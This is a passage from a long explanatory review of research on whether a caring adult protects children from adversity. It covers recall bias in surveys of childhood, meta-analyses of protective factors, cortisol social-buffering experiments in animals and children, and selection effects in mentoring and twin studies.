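Adults' reports of their childhood often disagree with what others recorded at the time. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 studies, with 25,471 participants, that had both kinds of information. Agreement was 0.19 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, 52% of people with a childhood record of maltreatment did not report it later, and 56% of people who reported maltreatment had no matching record. Neither source is a perfect standard. Child protection services, for example, miss many cases. Still, surveys of adults and childhood records would often place different people in the "four or more ACEs" group.

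How researchers ask about childhood affects how closely adults' answers match earlier records. Nivison, Filetti and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited*, compared records from birth to age 17 with interviews at ages 19 and 26 about childhood relationships, and found a kappa of 0.56 for agreement on abuse. Such interviews are too expensive for most large surveys.

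These studies tested memories of abuse. They don't show whether people remember a supportive adult any more accurately, which matters more here. Suppose, with invented figures, that support makes no difference to well-being. Of 1,000 adults, 800 are well and 200 have low well-being, and half of each group always had a trusted adult. Now suppose that a third of the supported people with low well-being, looking back in a bleak mood, say "sometimes" when the truth was "always". Then 67 of the 200 report always having had support and 133 do not, while the well people still split 400 to 400. Errors in memory alone would then produce an odds ratio of 2.0 for lacking support, slightly below Bellis's odds ratios for well-being, which were between 2.1 and 2.5.

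This doesn't show that the real result arose in this way. Bethell's group could not test whether depressed people recall fewer positive experiences, but they pointed to studies that had found no such bias for ACEs. The risk of bias is greatest when the outcome is a feeling. Bellis's well-being questionnaire asked how often people had felt close to others in the past two weeks, which is similar to asking whether they had someone to talk to. Smoking is less open to this bias, and its association with support was much weaker.

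Surveys that rely on memory can also hide a benefit of social support, because they can miss maltreated people who had it. Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Psycho‐social factors associated with disagreement between prospective and retrospective measures*, studied British twins who had been assessed for maltreatment between the ages of 5 and 12. The maltreated twins who did not report it at 18 had more social support and better mental health than those who did.

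In a survey like Bellis's, a maltreated child who found support and recovered might therefore appear as an adult with few ACEs. The supported people left in the high-ACE group would be the ones still struggling, so support would look less useful to maltreated children than it had been. The size of this effect is uncertain because Coleman's group identified maltreatment in only 290 people by either method, but it could be one reason buffering did not appear for well-being on the odds scale.

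### Stability and quality

A survey with one question about support can't measure what the Harvard council means by a stable, committed relationship, even if people remember their childhoods perfectly. Someone who confided in the same grandmother for 18 years would answer "always", but so might someone who relied on a mother until the age of nine, then an aunt, then a football coach. Toddlers don't talk about personal problems, so most people probably answer about their later childhood, whereas the council's argument relies heavily on the early years. The answers also don't show whether the support came before, during or after the adversity.

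The answers also tell us little about the quality of the support. An adult who listened well for ten minutes a week could get the same answer as one who cooked, helped with homework and went to see the head teacher. Ashton's survey did not record how much time the adults spent with the child, or whether a supportive adult had also caused some of the ACEs.

Bellis's cut-off at "always" also puts people who had a trusted adult most of the time in the same group as people who never had one. A child who had a good teacher for two years would count as unsupported. If those two years helped, they would have improved that group's results and made support look less valuable than it was.

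## Reviews that compare protective factors

The surveys measured support on its own or combined it with other good experiences, so they cannot show whether a caring adult matters more than self-control, friends or a good school. Reviewers can compare these factors across dozens of studies and test whether a caring adult is the "single most common finding", as the Harvard council wrote.

### How the short list came about

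The best-known list of protective factors comes from *Ordinary Magic* (2001), a review of three decades of resilience research by Ann Masten of Project Competence. She found that a small set of factors kept recurring, including connections to competent and caring adults in the family and community, thinking and self-regulation skills, a positive view of oneself, and the motivation to be effective. She wrote of adults in the plural and did not rank the factors.

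Masten drew on two kinds of study. Some compare groups of people, as Werner did with high-risk children who did well and those who did badly. Others fit equations to scores for adversity, support and competence, as the Minnesota researchers did. Both kinds pointed to the same few factors across hardships as different as divorce, poverty and dangerous neighbourhoods. But Masten did not report how many studies supported each factor, or average their results.

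Her review gives less support to the idea of buffering. She wrote that researchers had seldom found interactions between adversity and a protective factor, and that their results were inconsistent, perhaps because their methods differed or because interactions are hard to detect. The best evidence of buffering was for intelligence, which seemed to protect very disadvantaged children against conduct problems. Good parenting also seemed to protect children against antisocial behaviour.

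In a 1999 study, Masten and colleagues grouped young people by adversity and competence. The resilient group, who were competent despite high adversity, had much the same intelligence, parenting and self-image as competent young people who had faced little adversity. Both groups differed markedly from those who were doing badly after similar adversity to the resilient group. The same factors were associated with doing well at both levels of adversity, which suggests a general benefit. But very few young people were doing badly after little adversity, so the researchers could not check whether poor parenting is also associated with failure when adversity is low. If it is not, good parenting is a buffer against adversity.

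### Counting studies and pooling effects

Some reviews count how many studies report each protective factor. Meta-analyses instead average the size of each factor's association across studies, usually giving more weight to larger studies. The two methods can rank the same factors differently.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 studies of 300 children each look for factors associated with doing well. Adult support is easy to ask about, so 80 studies measure it, while only 20 measure self-regulation. Suppose also that the true correlation with doing well is 0.10 for adult support and 0.25 for self-regulation, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. A study of 300 children will fail to detect a correlation of 0.10 more often than not, but will almost always detect one of 0.25.

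| | Adult support | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation with doing well | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Studies that measure it | 80 | 20 |
| Studies that find a significant benefit | 33 | 20 |
| Share of studies that find one | 41% | 99% |

Adult support ranks first by number of studies, 33 to 20, but its association with doing well is much weaker. A correlation of 0.10 means that about 53% of children with above-average support do better than average, compared with 47% of those with below-average support. At a correlation of 0.25, the figures are 58% and 42%.

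Counting significant results can also make a real effect look doubtful. In this example, 47 of the 80 studies find no significant benefit from adult support, so a reviewer might reasonably call the evidence mixed. Pooling the 24,000 children from all 80 studies would put the correlation between about 0.09 and 0.11, which is small but clearly above zero.

Researchers have measured some protective factors far more than others. According to *A Systematic Review of Community-Level Protective Factors in Children Exposed to Maltreatment*, which covers 44 studies, resilience researchers concentrated until recently on the child and the family and neglected the community. Parents therefore had far more chances than neighbours or youth clubs to appear on lists of protective factors.

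### What 22 cohort studies found

Fritz, de Graaff and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Amenable Resilience Factors*, used stricter criteria than most reviewers. They included only studies that measured a factor before the mental health outcome and tested whether it buffered young people against adversity or mediated its effects. These and other requirements reduced 220 candidate studies to 22. Under these criteria, a factor that helped young people equally whether or not they had faced adversity could fail, however large the benefit was.

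The 22 studies covered 15 kinds of adversity and nine kinds of mental health problem, and were too varied to pool, so Fritz and colleagues counted the factors that had support. These were 13 of 25 factors in the child, such as high self-esteem and low rumination (dwelling on one's troubles), 6 of 12 in the family, and 1 of 5 in the community. The share was about the same for family factors as for the child's own traits and skills. The table separates buffering from mediation, using the results the review lists for each factor in each study.

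| | Examined for buffering | Found | Examined for mediation | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's traits and skills | 10 | 4 | 19 | 10 |
| Family | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Friends, school and wider support | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The zero for friends is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because in all three cases an association that the mediation test requires was missing, and the researchers did not run the test.

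Buffering appeared in half of the family cases, more than Masten's review would suggest. But a case usually counted as a success even if only one result was significant, and many studies tested several outcomes. In an American study of community violence, for example, the extended family's support buffered teenagers against aggression and rule-breaking but not against anxiety and depression, and this counted as a success. Fritz and colleagues were stricter with a study of marital conflict in which positive parenting acted as a buffer in only one of 12 tests. They rightly counted it as a failure, since 12 independent tests of a factor with no effect would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time.

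The results of the ten family cases differed by where the adversity came from. Four cases concerned violence outside the home: rocket attacks on Israel, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict more broadly, and (in two cases from one study) violence in American neighbourhoods. Family support or good parenting was a buffer in all four. The other six concerned marital conflict, physical abuse, sexual abuse, a parent's mental illness, accumulated family adversity and a mixture of bad events. Only one of those six showed a buffering effect, from a good family climate for children of parents with mental health problems.

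This pattern fits one explanation for the result of the 2026 study of adult distress, that parents protect children less well against harm in which they play a part. But the pattern comes from only nine studies, and nobody predicted it before seeing the results. If it is real, parents are the best buffer for a child in a war, but a child whose parents contribute to the harm needs support from someone else.

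The study of rocket attacks is one of the few that compared several kinds of supporter. Among its 332 Israeli adolescents, support from the immediate family weakened the link between rocket attacks and later depression, and between the attacks and later violence by the adolescents themselves, but not the link with anxiety. Support from school staff or friends did not weaken any of these links. This result counts against the idea that a teacher can do what parents do. A study of this size should detect a moderate buffering effect but could miss a small one.

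Of the 42 factors, 38 appear in only one study. Only positive parenting and support from the immediate family had supporting evidence from more than one. Both concern caring adults, which gives some support to the Harvard council's view. But for each factor, one study found buffering and the other found mediation, so neither buffering result was replicated.

### One adult or several

The 42 factors do not include the number of supportive adults a child has, so the review cannot show how much a second or third adult adds. Three factors concern one particular parent, and the evidence did not support any of them. In a study of parents with drinking problems, good communication with the mother or with the father did not mediate the link between the parents' drinking and their teenagers' behaviour. In a Canadian sample of 6,780 young people, a supportive mother did not weaken the link between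 sexual abuse and mental health problems. Fritz and colleagues suggested that support from the family as a whole may matter more than support from any one member.

That would count against the "at least one adult" claim, but two studies are weak evidence. The Canadian result is also consistent with a general benefit, in which abused and non-abused children gain equally from a supportive mother. Studies that measure only the mother's support also ask a different question, because they count a child with a distant mother and a devoted father or grandmother as unsupported, even though that child has one caring adult.

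A fair test of whether one supportive adult is enough would count each child's supportive adults and compare children who have none, one, two or more at the same level of adversity. Ashton's survey compared people with different numbers of supporters, but it relied on memory and did not separate levels of adversity. The reviews contain nothing closer to such a test.

### Pooled results on violence and maltreatment

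Yule, Houston and Grych (2019) pooled 118 studies of children exposed to violence, with 101,592 participants. For each of eleven factors, they estimated how strongly it was associated with doing well, whether that association remained after accounting for the violence (an additive effect, or general benefit), and whether the factor helped more when there was more violence (buffering). Effects were generally larger in the 71 studies that measured everything at one time than in the 47 that followed children over time, as one would expect if a child's current state affects reports of support.

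In the studies that followed children over time, self-regulation, family support, school support and peer support each had an additive effect, a buffering effect or both, so some of them may not be buffers. The results were similar for maltreatment, violence between parents and violence in the community. Caring adults in the family, and probably at school, are therefore among the protective factors with the strongest evidence, along with friends and the child's own self-control.

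Later summaries simplified this result. Fares-Otero, Carranza-Neira and colleagues (2025), in *Child maltreatment and resilience in adulthood*, described it as evidence for self-regulation and social support. Public Health Post's *Resilience in Recovery*, written for the general public, covered it in one sentence, which called good relationships, whether with adults or with other young people, "the most robust predictors" of how well these children do. That sentence omits self-regulation, so a reader would conclude that relationships predicted outcomes better than any other factor.

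In an earlier meta-analysis of child maltreatment, which pooled data on 19,300 participants, Lazdauskas found instead that the child's own characteristics were somewhat more related to resilience than relationships or the community were. But he warned that in early childhood it is hard to tell the correlates of resilience from normal healthy functioning. A child with good self-control behaves well almost by definition, so measuring resilience by good behaviour favours self-control over a caring adult as a predictor. Ranking the two also ignores the possibility that the adult taught the child self-control.

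The evidence is more mixed where violence is common. *Impact of exposure to community and school violence during adolescence*, a systematic review of African research, covers four studies of what might weaken the effects of physical violence. In one, a good school climate reduced post-traumatic stress after mild to moderate violence but not after more severe violence, and parental warmth made no significant difference. In a larger study in South Africa and Kenya, feeling connected to parents weakened the link between violence and depression. A third found only a minimal effect of social support. These mixed results could mean that the effect is real but too small for every study to detect, or that it depends on the setting.

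### Whether agreement counts as evidence

Masten argued that agreement among such different studies is itself evidence for the short list. This is a good argument against the results being due to chance. If adult support had no association with doing well, only about two of the 80 studies in the invented example would report a significant benefit by accident, but 33 do. It is also hard to see how a quirk of one questionnaire, country or type of hardship could produce the same result in all the others.

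But agreement among studies rules out only errors that differ from study to study. If likeable children attract caring adults in Hawaii, London and Minnesota alike, selection biases every study in the same direction, and the studies will agree on the wrong answer. Masten described a study in which good parenting predicted later gains in children's competence, and children's competence predicted later improvements in parenting. More studies of this kind make the association more certain without showing how much of it the adults caused.

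The evidence for parents is stronger. A 1999 randomised trial by Marion Forgatch and David DeGarmo tested a programme to improve parenting after divorce. Parenting improved, and the children appeared to do better as a result. This supports the part of the short list of protective factors that concerns parents, but it does not show that a neighbour or teacher would have the same effect.

### Which outcomes, which adults and how large an effect

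In the 44 studies of maltreated children, researchers usually defined resilience as the absence of serious symptoms. Only five teams defined it as the presence of something good, such as self-esteem, well-being or success at school. The distinction matters for caring adults because Antunes, Camilo and colleagues (2026) found that, among survivors of child sexual abuse, supportive relationships such as a caregiver's emotional support were associated with symptoms but not with well-being. The same was true of self-control and managing emotions. Only sources of meaning, such as spirituality, were associated with both. Their review pooled 50 reports with 12,345 participants, and its abstract appears in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography *Resilience Among Victims of Child Maltreatment* (2026).

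This is nearly the reverse of Bellis's result, in which low well-being was the outcome most consistently associated with lacking a trusted adult. The samples and questionnaires differ, and Bellis's respondents rated their support and well-being in the same interview. Antunes's analysis included only survivors of abuse, so it also cannot show whether support helps abused children more than it helps others.

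The evidence of buffering is most consistent for conduct problems. Masten found that parenting buffered against antisocial behaviour, and in the studies of rocket attacks and neighbourhood violence, family support protected teenagers against violent or disruptive behaviour more reliably than against anxiety.

The effects are mostly small. Lazdauskas described his overall effects that way, and most of the studies that Fritz's team reviewed did not report an effect size for the protective factor. Fares-Otero's meta-analysis of 183 studies allows a rough, indirect comparison, because it measures the association between maltreatment and adult resilience (qualities such as self-esteem, coping and well-being). For emotional abuse and emotional neglect, which come closest to the lack of a caring adult at home, the correlations ran from −0.21 to −0.32. At −0.32, about 40% of people with above-average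 neglect have above-average resilience, compared with 60% of people with below-average neglect. Even this may overstate the association, because only 15 of the 203 studies in the wider review followed people over time, and most relied on adults' memories of maltreatment. It would be surprising if a supportive teacher or neighbour made a larger difference than parents who neglect a child emotionally.

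The adults in these associations are mainly parents and other relatives. Support from school staff was among the kinds that remained protective in Yule's pooled results, but it did not act as a buffer in the Israeli study. Neighbours, coaches and family friends are common in the best-known stories about resilient children, but they are not a separate factor in any of the 22 cohort studies.

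## Experiments on how a caregiver calms the stress response

In laboratory experiments, researchers put children under mild stress, randomly choose which ones have a parent with them, and measure the stress hormone cortisol. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the parent's presence caused the difference. Researchers who follow or survey people cannot choose who gets a caring adult, so they can never quite rule out that likeable children attract more support. The experiments last only an hour or two, however.

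Psychologists call this effect social buffering. *Social buffering by siblings in childhood and adolescence* uses the term to mean that a companion's presence weakens the body's response to a sudden stressor. In the surveys, by contrast, buffering means that an adult helps more as adversity rises. Most of the experiments expose every child to the same stressor, so they can show that a companion helps under stress, but not that the companion helps more when the stress is greater.

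### From a threat to cortisol and back

The body reacts to a threat quickly with adrenaline, which raises heart rate and blood pressure, and more slowly with cortisol. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* (Filetti, Kane-Grade and Gunnar, 2023) describes how the body produces cortisol. Brain circuits that detect a threat send signals to a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. These cells release a hormone called CRH, which travels a short way through the blood to the pituitary gland. The pituitary then releases a second hormone, ACTH, which travels through the bloodstream to the adrenal glands above the kidneys and makes them produce cortisol.

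Most cortisol in the blood is bound to a carrier protein and inactive. The rest enters cells, where it attaches to two types of receptor and changes which genes are active. One type binds cortisol so readily that it is mostly full at ordinary levels. The other fills up only when cortisol is high, as it is under stress or at the daily peak shortly after waking.

Rising cortisol also sets off mechanisms that stop its own production, and the body clears what is left. Trauma can disturb this system. The National Scientific Council on the Developing Child describes a gene whose protein keeps cortisol out of the cell nucleus. After early trauma, cells make more of this protein under stress, which mutes the stress response. This protects the child during the trauma, but if it persists, it can leave the child less able to respond to help or to later challenges.

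Cortisol peaks in the blood about 20 to 25 minutes after the signals reach the hypothalamus, and in saliva two or three minutes later. Researchers therefore have to keep collecting saliva well after the stressor ends. They also have to test children at similar times of day, because the same stressor produces a smaller rise near cortisol's morning peak.

A caregiver could act on this chain at several points, by making the situation seem less threatening, stopping the hypothalamus from reacting, or speeding up the recovery afterwards. Researchers know most about this in rats, because they can manipulate each step.

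### What a mother rat does to her pup

The neuroscientist Regina Sullivan and her colleagues gave rat pups a mild electric shock together with a new smell, and later tested whether the pups approached or avoided the smell. Pups less than ten days old learn to approach it. The amygdala, a brain region involved in learning fear, does not yet take part in this learning. From about day 10, a shock raises corticosterone (the rat equivalent of cortisol) and engages the amygdala, and a pup tested alone learns to avoid the smell. Until about day 15, the mother's presence can reverse this.

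| Pups aged 10 to 15 days, during the shocks | Corticosterone | Later response to the smell |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Rises | Avoid it |
| With the mother | Stays low | Approach it |
| Alone, after a drug that lowers corticosterone | Stays low | Approach it |
| With the mother, plus added corticosterone | High | Lose the preference |

The last two rows show that the mother changes what the pup learns by keeping its corticosterone low. In the drug experiments reported in *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment produces distinctive infant trauma processing*, a low level was enough without her. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* reports that her presence no longer works if researchers give the pup corticosterone, even if they put it only into the amygdala. She doesn't have to do anything, since an anaesthetised mother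 works too. *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma* explains that her smell travels through the pup's olfactory system to the hypothalamus and stops the chain at its first step.

The effect on the hormone can be complete. In *Intact maternal buffering of stress response in infant rats despite altered responsivity*, an experiment with about 100 pups aged six or seven days, shocks raised corticosterone far above its resting level. When a calm mother was present, the level was no different from that of pups that had received no shock. (Sullivan's group dates the hormone response to shock from day 10, so the laboratories disagree about when it starts.)

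The mother's effect isn't necessarily good for the pup. With her there, the pup learned to approach a smell that came with pain. Staying close to the mother whatever happens probably helps a helpless pup survive, but the same mechanism could attach a young animal to a caregiver who hurts it. Researchers have found a similar effect in children. According to *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology*, children who learned that a signal meant something unpleasant later preferred it if their mother had been with them, and disliked it if they had been alone. A child who is calm beside a parent may therefore be safe, or may be failing to learn about a danger.

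Not every companion reduces an animal's stress response. Young rhesus monkeys raised with an artificial mother had less cortisol after an hour in a strange cage if it was there, according to *Psychological Stress, Its Reduction, and Long-Term Consequences*. In squirrel monkeys, however, some friendly companions did not lower cortisol. In *Cortisol responses and social buffering*, Hennessy, Hornschuh and Kaiser (2006) put male guinea pigs in an unfamiliar place for four hours. Their mother's presence lowered their cortisol before weaning, while an unfamiliar female's presence lowered it only around adolescence. A recent meta-analysis of rat experiments, summarised in *Social Behavior and Neurogenesis*, found that the benefit of company varies with the stressor, the timing and the companion.

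### Secure and insecure infants

Human infants differ in how well their parents calm them. Researchers often study this with the Strange Situation, a short procedure in which a parent leaves a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room and then returns. Securely attached infants seek comfort and settle. Avoidant infants tend to ignore the parent, and ambivalent infants cling but resist comfort.

Spangler and Grossmann collected saliva before the procedure and 15 and 30 minutes after it. In secure infants, cortisol had fallen slightly by the last sample, and other studies also found little or no rise in these infants. Among insecure infants, Spangler and Grossmann found a rise in both the avoidant and ambivalent groups, but a later study by Spangler and Schieche found one only in the ambivalent group, according to *Attachment classification, psychophysiology and frontal EEG asymmetry across the lifespan*.

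In a 1996 study of toddlers, the psychologist Megan Gunnar, a member of the Harvard council, and her colleagues found that secure attachment made the most difference to cortisol in inhibited children, who are wary of anything new. Fearful toddlers with a secure attachment could be visibly upset without a large cortisol response. Gunnar also worked on a 2018 study of toddlers from poor or nearly poor families who were having injections at a routine check-up. The insecurely attached toddlers had higher cortisol even though the adult who had brought them was in the room, so a parent's presence is evidently not enough to calm every child's stress response.

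But researchers can't randomly assign infants to secure attachments. An easy temperament could explain the good relationship, as it could on Kauai, and also the mild hormone response, so the infant studies can't show how much of the difference in that response the parent caused.

### Parent or stranger at nine and at fifteen

With older children, researchers can assign the companion at random. In *Parent Support is Less Effective in Buffering Cortisol Stress Reactivity for Adolescents*, Hostinar, Johnson and Gunnar (2014) gave 40 children aged 9 or 10 and 41 adolescents aged 15 or 16 a version of the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a person gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of judges. Each participant prepared the speech with support from either a parent or a stranger.

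Cortisol rose clearly in children who prepared for the speech with a stranger, but did not rise in children who prepared with a parent. The parent's help ended before the speech began, so a few minutes of preparing together protected children from a later stressor. Among the adolescents, cortisol rose whether a parent or a stranger had helped them.

Doom, Hostinar and colleagues (2015), in *The Roles of Puberty and Age in Explaining the Diminished Effectiveness*, investigated why a parent's calming effect on cortisol disappears. They tested 75 young people aged 11 to 14, when classmates can be at very different stages of puberty. The loss of the effect was associated with puberty, not age. The participants' own reports of stress did not follow the same pattern, so a teenager's cortisol may be a poor guide to whether a parent has comforted her.

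The result for adolescents is less certain than the one for children. With about 20 people in each group, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Hostinar's group could easily have missed a modest benefit for 15-year-olds, but not the complete disappearance of a strong response in 9-year-olds.

Brain scans suggest a similar change with age. When young children see fearful faces, activity in the amygdala rises and falls with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to regulate emotion. In adolescents and adults, activity in one region rises as it falls in the other, which many neuroscientists take to mean that the prefrontal cortex is restraining the amygdala. Dylan Gee and her colleagues found that a photograph of the child's mother reduced amygdala activity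 in children but not in adolescents, and temporarily made the children's pattern of activity more like an adult's. These results don't show that the mother was substituting for an immature part of the brain. As *Pubertal development mediates the association between family environment and brain structure* points out, the scans show only a correlation between the two regions, and the amygdala could be acting on the prefrontal cortex.

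In the comparison group of Hostinar's experiment, strangers were there to support the children, but the children's cortisol rose anyway. So at age nine, a pleasant adult does not calm the stress response as a parent does, at least not within minutes of meeting the child. This matters for the claim about one caring adult because an assigned mentor also starts out as a stranger. The experiment did not test support from a grandmother, or from a teacher the child has known for years.

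The council's evidence on other adults is weaker. In its 2026 paper, the council wrote that a caring neighbour or teacher can protect a child whose parents are not consistently supportive, but it cited a review of how economic strain affects families, not an experiment on stress hormones. Studies of child care provide more direct evidence. Young children in poor-quality care, with many children per adult and harsher treatment, have larger rises in cortisol over the day than children in better care. Families short of money are more likely to use poor-quality care, so the difference may be partly due to conditions at home.

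### Children adopted from orphanages

*Early Social Deprivation and the Social Buffering of Cortisol Stress Responses* tested whether a parent's ability to calm a child depends on the child's early experience. It used the same parent-or-stranger design with 40 children adopted from orphanages in other countries by the age of five and 40 non-adopted children. The children were about ten, and the adopted ones had joined their families 7.6 years earlier on average. Parents calmed the cortisol response of the non-adopted children but did not have the same effect on the adopted children. Poor support from the adoptive parents during the test did not seem to be the reason.

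*Parental emotional support and social buffering in previously institutionalized and typically developing children and adolescents* covers 159 young people aged 9 to 10 or 15 to 16, of whom 78 had lived in institutions before being adopted. Only emotionally supportive parents lowered the cortisol response of the adopted children and adolescents, and the same was true for non-adopted adolescents. Children who lacked early care may therefore be harder to calm, but a very supportive parent may still be able to calm them when an ordinary parent cannot.

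That idea is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited. The 159 participants fall into eight groups by adoption, age and companion, with only about 20 in each, and dividing the parents by how supportive they were makes the groups smaller still. Children were not randomly assigned to supportive parents, and a child who accepts comfort may prompt a parent to give more of it. The three papers also seem to share participants. The 81 non-adopted young people match the 40 children and 41 adolescents of the 2014 experiment in number and age, so the later paper is probably a further analysis of the same data rather than a replication.

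Children from institutions often have a blunted cortisol response to begin with, which also makes a parent's calming effect harder to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a speech raises cortisol by 4 units in a typical child and by 1 unit in an adopted child, and that a parent prevents the whole rise in both. The parent's effect is then 4 units for the first child and only 1 for the second, and an experiment with 20 children in each group would probably miss the smaller effect. Researchers could wrongly conclude that the adoptive parent had not calmed the child's stress response.

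The blunting may not be permanent. Filetti and colleagues describe research that followed adopted children for several years and found that their cortisol responses became less blunted as they went through puberty. Puberty may be a second period, after infancy, when the stress system adjusts to its surroundings. Parents also seem to lose their effect on cortisol during puberty, so by the time an adopted child's response looks typical, a parent may be less able to calm it.

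Animal work offers a partial parallel. In *Infant Trauma Alters Social Buffering of Threat Learning*, a mother's presence did not calm maltreated rat pups at 18 days. By 28 days this calming effect, called social buffering, had returned, but without the prefrontal cortex, which normally plays a part by that age. Because the researchers chose which pups were maltreated, the difference can be attributed to the maltreatment. Children in orphanages may differ from other children in ways that began before they arrived, such as poor nutrition in the womb, so better evidence on them comes from a trial that randomly assigned some to foster care.

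### Positive, tolerable and toxic stress

The National Scientific Council on the Developing Child turned this research into three categories that are now common in policy documents. *Excessive Stress Disrupts the Architecture of the Developing Brain* (2005) set out the categories and introduced the term "toxic stress". The table follows the 2014 edition.

| | The body's response | The council's examples | The part adults play |
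|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Moderate and short | An injection, new people, a new nursery | They help the child learn to manage it |
| Tolerable | Strong enough to harm the brain, but usually limited in time | A death in the family, a frightening accident, a bitter divorce | Their continuing support lets the child recover |
| Toxic | Strong, frequent or prolonged | Severe, chronic abuse | Often absent |

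The categories are easy to remember, and they rightly focus on the child's response rather than the event. But they are defined partly by whether the child has a supportive adult. The council wrote that tolerable stress occurs "always in the context of ongoing, supportive relationships with adults". If a girl's father dies and she has no supportive adult, but her stress response still settles within a few weeks, her stress is neither toxic, because the response did not last, nor tolerable, because she had no support. The scheme has no category for children like her, so it cannot show how much the adult matters.

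The problem is worse on the council's web page for the paper, which defines toxic stress as what happens when children go through severe, prolonged adversity "without adult support". The claim that a supportive adult prevents toxic stress is then true by definition.

Working Paper 18, from 2026, replaces the three categories with a continuum. It runs from a positive stress response, in which the body reacts and returns to its resting state, to a toxic one, in which the reaction is strong, frequent and prolonged. Experiences that would once have been in the tolerable category, such as a serious illness, now lie between the two. The council explained that the old terms had helped to spread an oversimplified belief that all stress is dangerous. It now emphasizes that children need manageable challenges to develop a healthy response, and that severe neglect can leave the response too weak.

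The revision also mostly solves the definition problem. The toxic end of the continuum is now defined by the stress response itself, and responsive care is one of five influences on where a child falls. The others are the nature of the stressor (its severity, duration, predictability and controllability), the child's age, stable protection in the community, and the child's own sensitivity. Researchers can now ask how much a caring adult moves a child along the continuum, and they could find that the effect is small. The council did not estimate the size of any of the five influences.

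### Whether the calm adds up

None of the experiments with children followed them into adulthood to see whether those whose parent had helped with the speech led better lives, and there is no reason to expect one afternoon to make such a difference. The argument for a lasting benefit is that a good parent calms a child thousands of times, and a stress system that keeps returning to its resting state develops differently from one that is constantly active. Animal experiments support parts of this argument. The evidence from children is harder to interpret, partly because it is unclear which cortisol response is healthy.

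Hackman, Betancourt and colleagues (2013), in *Selective Impact of Early Parental Responsivity on Adolescent Stress Reactivity*, followed African American children from families of low socioeconomic status. They measured parental responsiveness when the children were four, and gave 55 of the children a version of the Trier test 11 to 14 years later. The children of responsive parents had larger cortisol responses, the opposite of what would be expected if good care produced a calmer stress system.

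Prolonged adversity can blunt the cortisol response, so the larger rise may be the healthier one and need not mean that responsive parenting harmed the children. The paediatrician Thomas Boyce and the psychologist Bruce Ellis proposed that children in very supportive homes stay reactive, which lets them benefit more from good surroundings, while moderate stress makes children less reactive and very harsh conditions make them more reactive. This theory would explain Hackman's result. But if care can raise or lower cortisol depending on the child's age and the harshness of the home, almost any finding will fit unless researchers say beforehand which one they expect.

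Hair cortisol avoids some of these difficulties because it reflects the hormone over months rather than an hour. *Emotional Availability as a Moderator of Stress for Young Children and Parents* covers 127 parents and their children, who were about 18 months old on average. Children whose parents had more adverse childhood experiences had more cortisol in their hair. When parents had many such experiences, their children's cortisol was lower if the parent was emotionally available, meaning sensitive and responsive to the child.

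This is buffering in the stricter sense used in the surveys, measured biologically rather than through people's memories of being loved. But the adversity was the parents' own, and the parents who had recovered best from it may also have had steadier jobs and calmer homes, either of which could lower a toddler's cortisol.

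## Twin, sibling and matched studies of who gets a caring adult

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to warm mothers or interested teachers for a whole childhood, so they have to deal with selection in other ways. Sociable, able children may attract caring adults, and a warm parent also passes on genes.

*How Informal Mentoring by Teachers, Counselors, and Coaches Supports Students’ Long-Run Academic Success* (Kraft, Bolves and Hurd, 2023) clearly shows the selection among American teenagers. It used Add Health, a study that has followed a nationally representative sample of school pupils since 1994–95. When the participants were 18 to 26, interviewers asked whether any adult other than a parent or step-parent had made an important positive difference in their lives since they were 14. About 15% named a teacher, counsellor or coach from their school years. As teenagers, they had differed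 in many ways from those who named nobody.

| As teenagers | Mentor at school | No mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Clubs and sports teams joined | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Had a disability | 9% | 18% |
| Interviewer found their personality attractive | 53% | 44% |
| Neither parent had finished high school | 9% | 20% |
| Household income | $49,595 | $40,427 |

A coach may have persuaded some mentored children to join a team, but coaches don't raise a family's income or the parents' level of education. So a simple comparison of children with and without mentors would overstate the benefits of mentoring.

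Selection can also work the other way. Teenagers are more likely to turn to an adult outside the family when they are under heavy stress. In one sample of eleventh-graders with a very important adult in their lives, 23% said the relationship began around a significant event, nearly always a bad one. Mentors who start helping children at their lowest point will therefore look less useful than they are.

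### Three routes from genes to experience

*How People Make Their Own Environments* (Scarr and McCartney, 1983) describes three ways a child's genes and surroundings come to match.

- **Passive:** biological parents provide both the genes and the home. An even-tempered mother gives her daughter a calm house and, quite possibly, an even temper. The girl might have been just as calm if an irritable stranger had raised her.
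- **Evocative:** a child's nature draws responses from other people. A cheerful boy who asks questions gets more of his teacher's time, much as the easy babies on Kauai drew warmer responses from their mothers.
- **Active:** people choose surroundings that suit them. A girl who loves running joins an athletics club and meets a coach there.

The coach may still help the girl a great deal, and the girl's love of running may explain only how they met. But the energy and persistence that took the girl to the club would also have helped her without a coach, and researchers cannot separate the two effects with a survey.

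Comparing siblings controls for most of the passive route, because they have the same parents and home, but it does not control for the evocative and active routes. Siblings, including fraternal twins, share on average only half of the genes that vary between people, so one may be naturally more likeable than the other. Identical twins share all their genes, so if a mother is warmer towards one twin and that twin also behaves better, genes cannot explain the difference.

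Researchers can therefore learn something from where an association disappears.

| Where the association holds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Among unrelated children, fraternal twins and identical twins | The relationship, or something else that one twin had and the other did not |
| Among unrelated children and fraternal twins only | Genes |
| Among unrelated children only | Genes together with the home that both twins share |

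Even identical twins can differ before anyone treats them differently. One may have been ill, or much smaller at birth, and that could affect both the mother's feelings and the child's behaviour. Comparing twins also can't measure the effect of anything a mother gives both children equally, such as affection, however much it helps them.

### When a mother is warmer to one twin

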